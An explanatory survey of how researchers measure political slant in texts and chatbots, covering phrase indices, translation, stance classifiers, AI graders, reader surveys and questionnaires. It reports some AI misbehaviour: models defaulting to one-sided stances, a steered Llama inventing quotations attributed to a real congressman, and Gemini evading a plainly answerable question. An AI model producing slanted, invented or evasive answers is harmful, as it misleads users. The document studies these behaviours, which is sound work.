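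### From parliament to manifestos, news and tweets

A new index also has to work on texts other than parliamentary speeches. The American versions had serious trouble with such texts, and German tests show a similar drop in performance. *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (Biessmann, 2016) trained classifiers on speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and tested them on the parties' election manifestos. The classifiers used counts of words and short phrases to choose among five parties for the parliament elected in 2009, or four for the one elected in 2013.

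The table gives average F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels for a party that are correct with the share of that party's texts that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Text | 2009 parliament | 2013 parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Other speeches | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Single manifesto sentences | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Manifestos divided into broad topics | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Half of the manifesto sentences had 12 words or fewer, and the top and bottom rows suggest that length explains much of the drop. When Biessmann combined everything a party wrote on one broad topic, such as the economy, the first classifier recognised most parties easily. The second classifier still failed on the Greens, attributing four of their eight topics to the Christian Democrats and four to the Social Democrats, the two sides of the governing coalition.

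Biessmann suggests that this happened because the government had adopted Green policies on nuclear and renewable energy. Tone could also have played a part, because parties mostly make promises in manifestos but mostly criticise in opposition speeches. In his data, the Social Democrats' average tone went from negative to positive when they moved from opposition into government. But tone can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier recognised seven of the eight topics in the manifesto of the Left party, which was also in opposition.

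He also trained a classifier to tell government parties from opposition parties. For the 2009 parliament, it classified 85% of speeches correctly but only 63% of manifesto sentences. Opposition parties had written 64% of those sentences, so answering "opposition" every time would have been as accurate. The language that distinguishes government from opposition in parliament is apparently of little use for identifying the same parties elsewhere.

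*Swedish Public Service* used parliamentary speeches from 2016 to 2021 to give words and phrases a political leaning, then scored articles from Sweden's public-service media. In most periods the articles leaned significantly to the right, although the public tends to see these media as left-leaning.

The public may be wrong, but there is another possible explanation for the index's result. Social Democrats led the Swedish government throughout those years, so much of the opposition was on the right. A reporter who covers hospital queues or asks a minister awkward questions may use the opposition's words, whichever side the opposition is on. Scoring the same media under a right-wing government would test this. If the articles then leaned left, the index would be detecting criticism of the government.

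A Polish study went in the opposite direction, from citizens to politicians. In *Does Twitter know your political views?*, Baran, Kajstura and colleagues (2022) collected about 187,000 tweets on disputed topics by nearly 10,000 users. They labelled each user with the party whose politicians' tweets the user liked most often. These labels matched human judgements 95% of the time. They trained HerBERT, a Polish language model, to recognise a user's party from a single tweet.

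With five parties to choose from, the model reached an F1 of about 0.65. When Baran and colleagues left one topic out of the training data and tested on it, F1 fell to between 0.40 (abortion) and 0.48 (disputes with the European Union). On tweets by politicians, F1 was 0.35. They describe the 0.35 as a score for whole profiles. The model had reached 0.85 on ordinary users' profiles with 13 tweets each, so the real drop may be larger than the drop from 0.65 to 0.35.

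HerBERT reads words in context, but it seems to have learned what each party's supporters say about particular disputes rather than a general way of speaking. It also did much better on large parties than on small ones, with an F1 of 0.76 for Law and Justice, the governing party, and 0.12 for the centrist Poland 2050. Baran and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to a shortage of examples and partly to opinions that are hard to distinguish from those of other parties.

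### What counts as a two-word phrase

The American lists consist mostly of bigrams because two words are often enough to name a policy in English, but other languages divide meaning into words differently.

German writes compound nouns as single words. One of the words most typical of Social Democrats in Biessmann's data was "Arbeitnehmerrechte" ("workers' rights"). A bigram containing it would include another word, as in "Arbeitnehmerrechte stärken" ("strengthen workers' rights"). An index of bigrams alone would spread its occurrences over many rare pairs and might drop them all. Software can split the compound, but one of the pieces is "Rechte", which can mean either "rights" or the political right.

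In Polish the difficulty is inflection. Inheritance tax is "podatek spadkowy" as the subject of a sentence, "podatku spadkowego" after "of" and "podatkiem spadkowym" after "with". Unless the software reduces all of these to one dictionary form, it counts them as different phrases and splits the total among them. Cutting off the endings, as the American studies did, is not enough, because it leaves "podatek" in one case and "podatk" in the others.

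Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program may treat 遗产税 (inheritance tax) as one word or as two ("inheritance" and "tax"). It counts as a bigram only if the program splits it in two. Two research teams could build different phrase lists from the same speeches just by using different software.

A researcher can address these problems by counting single words as well as longer phrases, reducing words to their dictionary forms and checking the results by hand. But the cut-offs that Gentzkow and Shapiro used to remove rare and common phrases suit English bigrams, so the researcher would need to set new ones for each language.

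### Lost partisan pairs

Translating everything into English to use an existing phrase list may erase partisan differences, though it seems easier. A partisan phrase often differs from its rival only in tone, and a good translation may use the same ordinary word for both.

Translation can erase the difference between "estate tax" and "death tax", for example. A German translator could reasonably use "Erbschaftsteuer", the name in German law, for either. A literal "Todessteuer" would keep the tone of "death tax" but would sound odd to most readers. Translating "Erbschaftsteuer" back into English normally gives "inheritance tax", which is on neither side of the American pair. If the translator chooses "estate tax" instead, the translation alone moves a text that originally said only "death tax" from one end of the two-phrase index described earlier (+1.30) to the other (−1.41).

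Partisan distinctions between single words can also be lost in translation. Hirst mentions research on Congress in which liberals preferred "gay" and conservatives "homosexual". Chinese has a standard word for both, 同性恋.

Canada's bilingual record shows that even professional translation can affect a classifier's accuracy. Hirst and colleagues ran the same experiments on the English and French versions of speeches. In the question periods of 1997–2000, accuracy was 96.9% in English and 89.5% in French. In the debates of 2006–08, it was 72.3% in English and 56.8% in French, where always guessing the larger side would have given 55.8%. The gap between the two languages in those debates is equivalent to about 36 of the 234 members. The researchers have no explanation for either difference. In the earlier debates, however, accuracy was slightly higher in French.

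De Vries and co-authors argued in 2018 that machine translation is good enough for some methods based on word counts. This is plausible for a method that sorts texts by topic, because a topic affects hundreds of words and a few poor translations make little difference. But the two phrases in a partisan pair may differ by only one word. If a 1,000-word text contains "death tax" twice and the translation uses "estate tax" instead, the other 998 words are unchanged. A method that compares all the words would treat the two versions as almost identical, while the two-phrase index would give them opposite scores. Testing whether translation is safe for a phrase index would therefore require checking each listed phrase.

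Translation errors may also affect some parties more than others. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) describe their earlier finding that language models translate European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left and far right. They also cite work by Shafiabadi and Yvon on translation errors that change a text's stance. An index that relies on translation could therefore be least accurate for the parties furthest from the centre.

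### The language of the prompt

A chatbot's political vocabulary necessarily changes with the language of the question, but it is harder to establish whether its slant changes too. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, in which the model chooses from fixed answers and produces little text to score.

That evidence is mixed. Language made a clear difference in Chatterjee's tests, and Lerner and Yvon review several other studies:

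- Helwe and colleagues (2025) found that language had a strong influence, but did not control for the effects of how the prompt was phrased.
- Labat and colleagues (2026) varied language and phrasing together and found that the effect of language depended on the question.
- Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that when further training in English changed a model's political leaning, the change carried over to four other languages.

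An older study by Durmus and colleagues found that models gave typically Western answers whether the questions were in English, Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Several of these results could reflect translation as well as the model, because the Durmus and Helwe teams both used machine translation to produce their questions. A mistranslated statement could look like a change of opinion.

Phrase indices could add evidence about wording, but German and English scores have different units and different zeros, so a lower score in German would not mean that a model is further left in German. Ranking several models within each language and checking whether the rankings match would be safer.

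### Which parties' texts models find predictable

Lerner and Yvon avoid phrase lists altogether. They gave models political texts in 37 languages and measured how well each model could predict them. The measure is perplexity. If a model assigns a text of L tokens the probability P, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1 ÷ L) × log₂ P)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lower values mean the text is easier for the model to predict. Lerner and Yvon consider a model fair if all parties' texts are equally predictable.

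Researchers tested the base and conversational versions of five models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series. They ranked five families of political parties by how well the models predicted their manifestos in each of ten languages. A family got 4 points in a language where its texts were the easiest to predict and 0 where they were the hardest, so a fair model would give each family an average of 2. The ranking used a related measure, the information needed per character, on texts of similar length.

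| Party family | Average points, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Perplexity is lowest for social democrats and next lowest for conservatives, ahead of both the liberals and the parties further left, so the results don't follow the left-right order. In the European Parliament, the largest Llama base model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group, and 21.7 for members outside any group. Lerner and Yvon conclude that models favour the traditional parties over smaller ones. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small group on the right, is an exception, with a perplexity of 17.9.

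Social democrats and conservatives are also the parties that most often govern in Europe, so the language of government may be easier for the models to predict. Portugal may be an example. The same Llama model needed an average of 521 bits of information for a speech by the Socialist Party, which governed the country until 2024. This was the lowest figure for any of the nine parties, compared with 592 bits for the far-right Chega and 598 for the small left-wing party Livre. But the Communists, who were in opposition, had the second-lowest figure, 539. Comparing a party's speeches before and after it lost office would help separate the two explanations.

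Further training hardly changed which parties' texts the models predicted well. In the European Parliament data, the perplexities of a model's base and conversational versions correlated at about 0.99 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Rozado, by contrast, found conversational models clearly closer to the Democrats than base models were. Both findings can be right, because Rozado measured what models write, while Lerner and Yvon measured how well models predict what others have written, and a model can predict a conservative manifesto well without ever writing like one.

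## Stance classifiers, AI graders and human readers

Researchers have to rebuild a phrase list for each country and language, and even a good list doesn't capture the meaning of the surrounding sentences. Stance classifiers, AI graders and human readers judge the meaning of a whole answer, so they can detect slant in an answer that contains no partisan phrase. But they can miss slanted wording that a phrase count would detect.

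### One tax question, three methods

A user might ask whether the United States should keep its tax on inheritances. One invented answer supports the tax in plain words: "Congress should keep the federal tax on inherited wealth. Few families pay it, and the government would have to replace the revenue." Another takes no side but repeats both parties' slogans: "Republicans want to abolish the 'death tax' and offer 'tax relief' to family farms. Democrats want to keep the 'estate tax' and oppose more 'tax breaks' for the rich."

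The table shows how each method would probably score these answers and a bare factual sentence that contains a slogan. The phrase scores come from the two-phrase index worked out earlier for "death tax" and "estate tax".

| Invented answer | Phrase index | Stance classifier | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax in plain words | no score, or 0 | supports the tax | leans left |
| Quotes both parties' slogans, takes no side | −0.05 | neutral | probably neutral |
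| "About 50,500 estates owed the death tax." | +1.30 | neutral | leans right, if the reader knows the slogan |

The plain-worded argument contains neither phrase, so the newspaper index would give it no score, and the index used on Reddit would give it a zero, which looks like neutrality. The factual sentence uses Republican wording but takes no position, so a stance classifier has no stance to detect.

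The balanced answer scores near the middle only because it uses each phrase once. If the user had asked about the "death tax" and the chatbot had repeated the term before giving both sides, two of the three uses would be "death tax", and the score would be (0.667 − 0.520) ÷ 0.368, or +0.40. A stance classifier should still label the answer neutral, and most readers would probably agree.

### Stance in realistic writing requests

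Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, measured stance in the kind of writing people ask chatbots to do. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests from 1.77 million opening messages in real conversations. To make a template, they removed the issue and any words that took a side but kept the rest, including spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about" followed by the issue. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combined with the templates, these make 2,490,576 prompts.

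They tested eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt. The stance classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, read each answer as a whole, while Political DEBATE in the Grokipedia study read one sentence at a time. It labelled answers from 1 (only the good side of the issue) to 5 (only the bad side), with a separate label for refusals. On 500 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its average F1 was 0.77. This rose to 0.88 when they merged the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side, and the classifier almost never mislabelled support as opposition or the reverse.

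The models often took sides. At least half of the answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the same label on 180 of the 212 issues. That label was neutral for 69 issues and positive or negative for the other 111. Some of the 111 are uncontroversial, such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. It was nearly always neutral on the ethics of abortion.

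A poem praising gender-inclusive language might not contain any phrases from Congress, so a phrase index could easily miss this kind of slant. The large number of templates makes it unlikely that one oddly worded prompt produced the result.

Default stances also affected how the model handled requests for the opposite stance. GPT-4o-mini usually complied with requests for a positive text on 167 issues and with requests for a negative text on 197. The more often it wrote only positively about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (r = −0.65). It often complied but added a point for the opposite side.

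A phrase index takes its two sides from Congress, but a researcher using stance labels must find out separately which party favours which policy. Röttger and colleagues did this for 20 issues using iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer yes-or-no policy questions. For each party's voters, they subtracted the share against a policy from the share in favour, and they did the same for each model's answers. Models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 of the 20 issues. On legalising same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, Democrats +0.96 and Republicans −0.24.

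This scale can make models look more extreme than they are, because it records how often a model supports a policy, not how strongly. A model that mildly favours a policy in every answer scores +1, while a population in which 70% of people passionately favour it scores +0.40. The direction of the lean is therefore more reliable than its size. Röttger and colleagues also say the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

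Models from different companies took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues compared the models' mixes of stances using Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Rozado applied to phrases. On the neutral prompts, the average difference between any two models was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was much less critical than the other models.

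A stance classifier needs no national phrase list, so researchers can use it on disputes that don't involve Congress. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues such as Kashmir, Crimea and the Aegean islands. A small Llama model labelled the 3,117 answers and a second model checked its labels. People then confirmed 58 of 60 randomly sampled labels, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 89% and 99%.

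Changing the language of the prompt affected stance more than any other technique Alali and colleagues tried. Models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. The researchers translated the answers into English before labelling them. This is less risky for stance than for phrases, since a statement that Greece is in the right survives translation better than a slogan does. Many of the prompts offered only two choices, such as Turkey or Greece, which helps explain why the models almost always picked a side.

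### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

An AI grader can follow much longer instructions than "label the stance", so it can also judge tone and fairness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question on border policy is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

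The grader was GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It scored each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist
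- refusing to answer without a good reason

A grader and a phrase index can score the same text very differently when it contains scare quotes. If a conservative user asks about the death tax and the chatbot keeps writing "death tax" in scare quotes, a phrase index will score the answer as Republican, while OpenAI's grader should penalise it for dismissing a Republican's point of view.

The worst-case scores for the two older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). OpenAI reports separately that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias. Emotionally charged questions caused more, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

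These scores don't show whether a model leans left or right. A model that always favours Democrats could get the same score as one that agrees with whoever is asking. A researcher can tell the two apart only by comparing answers to the liberal and conservative versions of a question, whereas a phrase index gives a left or right direction for every text it can score.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is hard to interpret. If 1% of responses are political, up to 1% of those could be biased, and if 0.1% are political, up to 10% could be. OpenAI accepts that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

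The test covers only text answers in American English, without web search. OpenAI checked the grader against its own reference answers and reports no comparison with readers outside the company.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model helps both sides equally well. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, one pair for each combination of nine task types and 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay supporting a Republican health policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Democratic one.

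In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of answers by choosing between three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave the third option a probability above 50%. The grader also checked for refusals and opposing arguments.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
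| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Two wholly one-sided essays can pass this test if they are equally good. The plain-worded argument for taxing inherited wealth would pass if the same model, when asked, argued equally well for abolishing the tax. A phrase index would probably place two such essays on opposite sides, with an average near the middle. Both methods can therefore miss a model's habit of favouring one side when the user has not asked it to.

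Even-handedness is different from balance within an answer. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, a figure Anthropic first published as 28% and corrected 11 days later. Refusals were rare, at 9% for Llama 4 and 3% to 5% for the Claude models.

The comparison between companies is less reliable because the models ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt includes instructions on political even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. In a later update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported similar scores for newer models, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

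Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so the developer, the subject and the grader in this test all share one view of what even-handedness means. To see whether the choice of grader mattered, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. That sounds high, but most pairs are even-handed, so graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

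κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two graders differed on 8% of pairs, which is more than the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini. Their κ was 0.55, which indicates moderate agreement and implies that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance. Two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree that often (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

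Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that AI graders are more consistent than people. But consistent graders can still make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer stated only that the issue is complex and people disagree about it. The Claude grader failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked. The Claude grader did not simply favour its maker's products, since it rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models.

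### What 10,007 readers saw

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked ordinary Americans to judge the slant of model answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and the death penalty. Then they showed survey respondents pairs of anonymous answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, or 18 each.

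Respondents said whether one of two answers was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives OpenAI's o3 an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats. Readers saw o3 as leaning left on 27 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Readers saw it as leaning left on six topics, right on three and unslanted on 21.

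If the average counts a left-leaning verdict as −1, a right-leaning one as +1 and no slant as 0, then −0.17 is fairly mild. For example, 30% of verdicts could have been "left", 13% "right" and 57% "no slant". Each evaluation compared two models, so each model had about 500 evaluations per topic. A topic with no perceived slant may have had one too small to detect with that many evaluations.

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. This agreement matters because a left-leaning rating from Republicans alone might only show that the answers were to the left of Republicans. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, and saw one in all eight companies'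 models, while Democrats saw one in seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and Elon Musk's xAI came second.

Hall's essay about the research, *AI's Political Architecture*, describes a later round covering the major models released by late summer 2025. This time readers placed xAI's Grok furthest left, and Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. In Hall's breakdown by party, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown.

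One of Alibaba's models answered the death penalty question by arguing for abolition on the grounds of fairness and the value of human life. As Harrison points out, it left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. Readers judged the answer to be left-leaning. They could notice the omission because they knew the usual arguments on the other side, whereas a phrase index can't score a missing argument.

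### What a neutrality instruction changes

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant in the answers. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was strongest among Republicans. Readers rated the neutral answers as better and were more willing to trust them.

The neutral answers were more likely to contain "balance", "careful", "complex", "sides" and "careful consideration". These words aren't associated with either party, so a phrase index would not count them. The index score would change only if the model also dropped partisan phrases or added some from the other side, as it might when presenting a second argument.

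A model could perhaps earn a neutral rating by adding balanced-sounding words to a one-sided argument. The neutral answers in the study did more than that. For example, Gemini's answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. But the words and the arguments changed together, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the ratings. GPT-5's leniency towards vague answers in Anthropic's test suggests that AI graders may also reward answers for sounding balanced even when their content isn't.

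Readers of every party seem to prefer neutral answers. Hall found that all groups gave their highest ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted, although Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers more highly than Democrats did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers more highly than Republicans did.

### The effect of a 30-word limit

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* reused the study's questions in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* A reporter coded by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words and at a 9th-grade reading level. The original study had allowed longer answers, and the change had large effects.

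*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test while removing these restrictions one after another. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

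The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Most Republicans would reject that idea too, so opposing it is poor evidence of a left-wing slant.

The *Post*'s instruction not to give the essay a title also seemed to affect the answers. The LessWrong essay suggests that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side, although the differences in that experiment were within the margin of error.

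A 30-word limit would be even worse for a phrase index, because most such answers would probably contain no listed phrase.

Even when GPT-5.5 answered without the limits, AI graders placed 67.4% of its answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. The graders judged the overall leaning of each answer, including emphasis and final recommendations. An answer can therefore present both sides and still favour one. The *Post*'s coding would count such an answer as balanced, and a phrase index might do the same if the answer used both parties' terms.

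### Can an AI grader stand in for readers?

Hiring thousands of readers for every new model is expensive, so companies have a reason to prefer AI graders. Hall objects that a company's model may be unable to detect biases it acquired in training, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades itself. He also reports that AI graders' verdicts often differ from those of real Americans. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally when asked but could not assess bias the way the respondents did.

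This seems to conflict with the television study, in which GPT-4o's grades correlated at 0.92 with human ratings. But the television sample was chosen to cover a wide range of slant, which raises correlations, and chatbot answers probably vary less. The study's three trained raters may also be easier for a model to match than a cross-section of the public.

AI graders do better when the task is narrow. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the *Post*'s reporter on 98% of answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the LessWrong essay, matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels. Those graders only had to identify which side's arguments an answer contained, not predict whether an American would find it slanted, which depends on the reader as well as the text.

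A grader with a constant lean would shift every score but leave the order of the models unchanged. The order can change if the grader is more sensitive to one side's arguments or rates a familiar writing style as fair. The viewpoint labels that GPT-4o-mini produced for Rozado could contain either error.

Human readers also make mistakes. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), researchers had models write deliberately biased articles, and human annotators identified the intended type of bias 75% of the time. Averaging many readers' judgments reduces this kind of error, but it can't correct a misconception that most of them share.

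### A partisan direction inside a model

Research on models' internal representations suggests another reason a grader's verdict might be poor. Llama 3.1 8B processes a text in 32 layers, each representing it as 4,096 numbers. Tam looked in every layer for the direction that best separates the two parties' tweets. That direction did little better than chance in the earliest layers, but its AUC was above 0.92 from layer 14 onwards.

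When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. An AUC can be converted only roughly to a percentage of correct answers. At layer 18, the two parties' tweets were on average 1.94 standard deviations apart along the partisan direction. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between their averages would sort about 83% of tweets correctly. The model evidently encodes more information about party than it uses when asked directly, and the same may be true of other models used as graders.

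Tam then tested whether this direction affects what the model writes. If h is the model's list of numbers for the text so far, and w is a list of length 1 that points in the partisan direction, then

h′ = h − (h·w)w

removes the partisan component. Adding a multiple of w instead pushes the model towards one party. Tam did this at layer 18 with 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects.

Some completions took opposite positions depending on whether the model was pushed left or right. The model wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed left, but called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right and attributed the criticism to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for such quotations.

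Other completions kept the same stance and changed only the style. On repealing Obama's health law, the model opposed repeal in both the left-leaning and right-leaning versions. The left-leaning version quoted a Democratic senator, and the right-leaning one listed medical associations. A stance classifier would give both the same label. A phrase index might not separate them either, since they differ in whom they cite.

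Removing the partisan component did not reliably make the text neutral. Afterward, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders blandly as representing Vermont, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction or re-emerge in later layers. The midpoint between two parties' tweets is therefore no more certain to be neutral than the midpoint between their speeches.

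### When the facts favour one side

Readers' perceptions are a sensible standard for judging slant on questions about values. People can agree on how many executions take place and still disagree about whether the state should carry them out, so no expert can say what the unslanted answer is. Hall says that such questions have no ground truth, and his team chose its topics with this in mind.

The standard works less well when evidence bears on the answer. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* points out that most Republicans used to cite it. Their party has since become more favourable to tariffs, so the same answer reporting that evidence may now strike some readers as left-wing. A phrase index rebuilt from recent speeches could shift in the same way.

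Perceptions of slant also depend on the reader. Most English-speaking countries have some form of public health insurance that conservatives accept, so an answer in favour of it might seem left-wing in Texas and unremarkable in Canada. All 10,007 respondents lived in the United States.

Rewarding perceived neutrality could encourage evasive answers. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. The reply was neutral on a question that had a plainly right answer. Harrison quotes Hall's view that neutrality is "not a panacea" and may have to give way on matters of fact or principle.

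Accuracy can't replace neutrality as the standard, because a writer can mislead with true statements. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* makes this point. Two answers about the inheritance tax could both be correct and still be slanted if one reported only how few estates pay it and the other only what it costs a family that has to sell land.

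It is also unclear how much of the models' lean comes from facts. Röttger and colleagues cite a finding by Fulay and colleagues that models trained to be truthful tend to lean left. Accurate answers may happen to match left-wing positions on some issues, or the training examples of truthful text may have been slanted. A study could separate accuracy from slant by having experts check the facts first and then asking readers to compare only the accurate answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

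According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required systems the government buys to demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Hall wrote in late 2025 that the administration's effort did not yet include guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. In June 2026, Schaul cited the order's demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" as background to the *Post*'s test. The choice of measure could matter a great deal to a company that sells to the government, because different measures can give different results. Grok 4 was even-handed in 96% of Anthropic's pairs, but the American readers surveyed in late summer 2025 placed Grok further left than any other major model.

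## Opinion surveys and political questionnaires

A questionnaire makes the model choose among fixed answers, whereas stance classifiers, AI graders and human readers judge text the model has written. Researchers gave such questionnaires to ChatGPT soon after its release, and much of the early evidence that chatbots lean left comes from them. They cost little to run and produce a single score, but that score can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions.

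### From an answer to a score

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". For each one, the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) sent each statement to the model in a separate request, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model had to reply with a number from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They ran the whole test four times with some randomness switched on, because without it a model gives almost the same answer every time.

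Each answer carries a weight. Eighteen statements count towards an economic score, 43 towards a social score and one towards neither. Suppose the four answers to the statement about taxing the rich have weights of −6, −3, +3 and +6 (invented numbers). If the model disagrees in three runs and agrees in one, the statement contributes on average

(−3 − 3 − 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = −1.5

The economic score is then

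(sum of the 18 average contributions ÷ 8) + 0.38

so this statement moves the score 0.19 points to the left. If all 18 contributions add up to −40, the score is −4.62, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

If the model had disagreed in all four runs, its score would have been another 0.19 points to the left. The English scores of three generations of OpenAI models differ by less than that (−5.65 for GPT-3.5, −5.68 for GPT-4o and −5.71 for GPT-5.2), so one different answer in one run could change their order.

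The test's publisher does not disclose its scoring rule. Chatterjee reconstructed it almost exactly, with a typical error of about 0.003 points. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) avoided the problem by submitting the models' answers to the official website.

Researchers can also read the probability a model assigns to each answer instead of counting the answers it gives. Some companies hide these probabilities, so *Political Plasticity* (2026) estimated them for those models by asking every question ten times with the randomness set to its maximum.

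### What the early studies found

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 conversational models 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which puts them on the libertarian left. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as moderates, and Rozado could not explain why.

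Later models have stayed in the same region. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English, Spanish and French, and all 15 economic scores were left of centre. The models' ranking was much less stable. Between four and five of the ten pairs swapped places when the language changed from English, although some of those pairs were nearly tied. GPT-3.5's score moved from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced the official translations with machine translations, so errors in the official versions can't explain it. But a second test, the Political Coordinates Test, produced different shifts for several models.

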